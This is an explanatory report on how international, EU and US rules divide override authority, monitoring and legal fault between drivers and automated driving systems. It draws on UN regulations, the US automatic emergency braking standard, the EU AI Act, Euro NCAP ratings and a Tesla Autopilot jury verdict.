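Article 34bis has been in force since July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021). It goes further by treating a vehicle as having a driver while an automated driving system controls it. The system must perform all operational and tactical functions in real time and comply with technical rules and national law. UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) explains that the article doesn't cover driver assistance, so someone using lane centring is still the driver.

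Article 34 bis removes the need for a human driver without assigning the driver's responsibility to anyone else. The version in *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), which the UK government presented to Parliament, also limits the article's effect to the country whose rules the automated driving system meets. Each country therefore has to decide who is responsible when a car drives itself.

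### Who can override whom

The table compares four UN regulations, the US standard for automatic emergency braking and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Who can override whom | Who monitors whom |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79, steering assistance | The driver can override the machine | For lane keeping, the machine checks that the driver's hands are on the wheel |
| UN Regulation 171, driver control assistance | The driver can override the machine | The driver monitors the road and the machine, which checks whether the driver is engaged |
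| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | The driver can override the machine | The machine monitors the road and whether the driver is available |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Some vehicles may have no controls for a person to use | The machine monitors the road |
| US standard 127, automatic emergency braking | The machine can brake without the driver, who gets no dedicated off switch | The machine monitors the road but need not monitor the driver |
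| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can override or stop the machine | People monitor the machine |

The steering regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets a driver override assistance by a deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object. An amendment reproduced by MarkLines also allows the car to steer by itself for a limited time to avoid a collision, including when the driver starts to change lanes into another vehicle's path. The driver can override this too, which makes it soft protection, the compromise Inagaki and Sheridan favoured for the same situation.

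Regulation 171 covers systems that help with both steering and speed. It took effect on 22 September 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). UNECE (2024) states that drivers "always remain responsible" and must permanently monitor the road and the system.

Regulators are considering letting drivers take their hands off the wheel more often. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an April proposal that would let cars operate without prompting drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Drivers would still have to monitor everything, and cameras would become the main evidence of their attention, although Ford's camera could not detect a phone held in line with the road.

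Regulation 157 removes that duty while the automated lane keeping is on. According to the text on Lexploria, the system does the driving and must manage all situations, including failures. The driver must be ready to take over when asked. Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles* describes checks that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. The regulation also requires a data recorder, which makes it easier to establish whether the driver or the system was driving.

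The driver can still override the system at any time. This right made sense when drivers had to watch the road, but it is riskier once the rules allow them to look away. A driver who has been reading could look up, misjudge the distance to a lorry and swerve into the next lane while the system was braking correctly.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted its first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs identifies as Regulation 185, covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations, partly to allow for vehicles without traditional driver controls (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*). If a passenger has no steering wheel or pedals, it makes little sense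 to trace a driving error to that passenger rather than to the people who designed, approved or operated the vehicle.

### Automatic braking and the AI Act

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires that drivers be able to override automatic emergency braking and switch it off. The US standard, which NHTSA issued in 2024, gives drivers much less authority over the system. It forbids manufacturers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to switch the braking off, except in police vehicles.

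As issued, the US standard was to apply to most new cars from September 2029. Those cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and brake for one at up to 90 mph. A car travelling at 75 mph, like the Ford in San Antonio, would therefore have to brake for a stopped vehicle but could hit it and still comply.

The standard also requires tests for false braking. The car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars, and must not brake more than 0.25 g harder than the driver commands. These tests can expose an obvious fault but not a rare one.

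Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer to Billings's principles. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. But it doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU approval laws. The European Commission has to take Article 14 into account when it adopts certain new rules on AI under those laws, but the Act sets no deadline for adopting them. In any case, emergency braking happens too fast for a person to oversee it this way.

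### Rating the driver's engagement

Euro NCAP has used its ratings to encourage manufacturers to keep drivers involved. In the assisted-driving scheme it introduced in 2020, a car gets up to 100 points for how well it assists and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged, but only the lower score counts. Euro NCAP then adds up to 100 points for safety backup, such as how the car responds to an unresponsive driver.

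In Euro NCAP's first round, a Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for backup. Euro NCAP adds only the lower of the first two scores to the backup score, so the car's total was 131 instead of 182, and it was graded "Moderate". This method is crude, since a machine that makes fewer mistakes may need less supervision, but it stops a manufacturer from making up for poor driver engagement with better assistance.

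### A jury divides the fault

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, between the driver and Tesla. The driver was using Autopilot in a Model S when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

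The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury evidently thought that a manufacturer could share the fault even when the driver had overridden its system. The percentages are a judgement about legal fault, not a measure of how much each side contributed as the ResQu model defines it.

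Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. Even if the verdict stands, another jury would be free to divide the fault differently.
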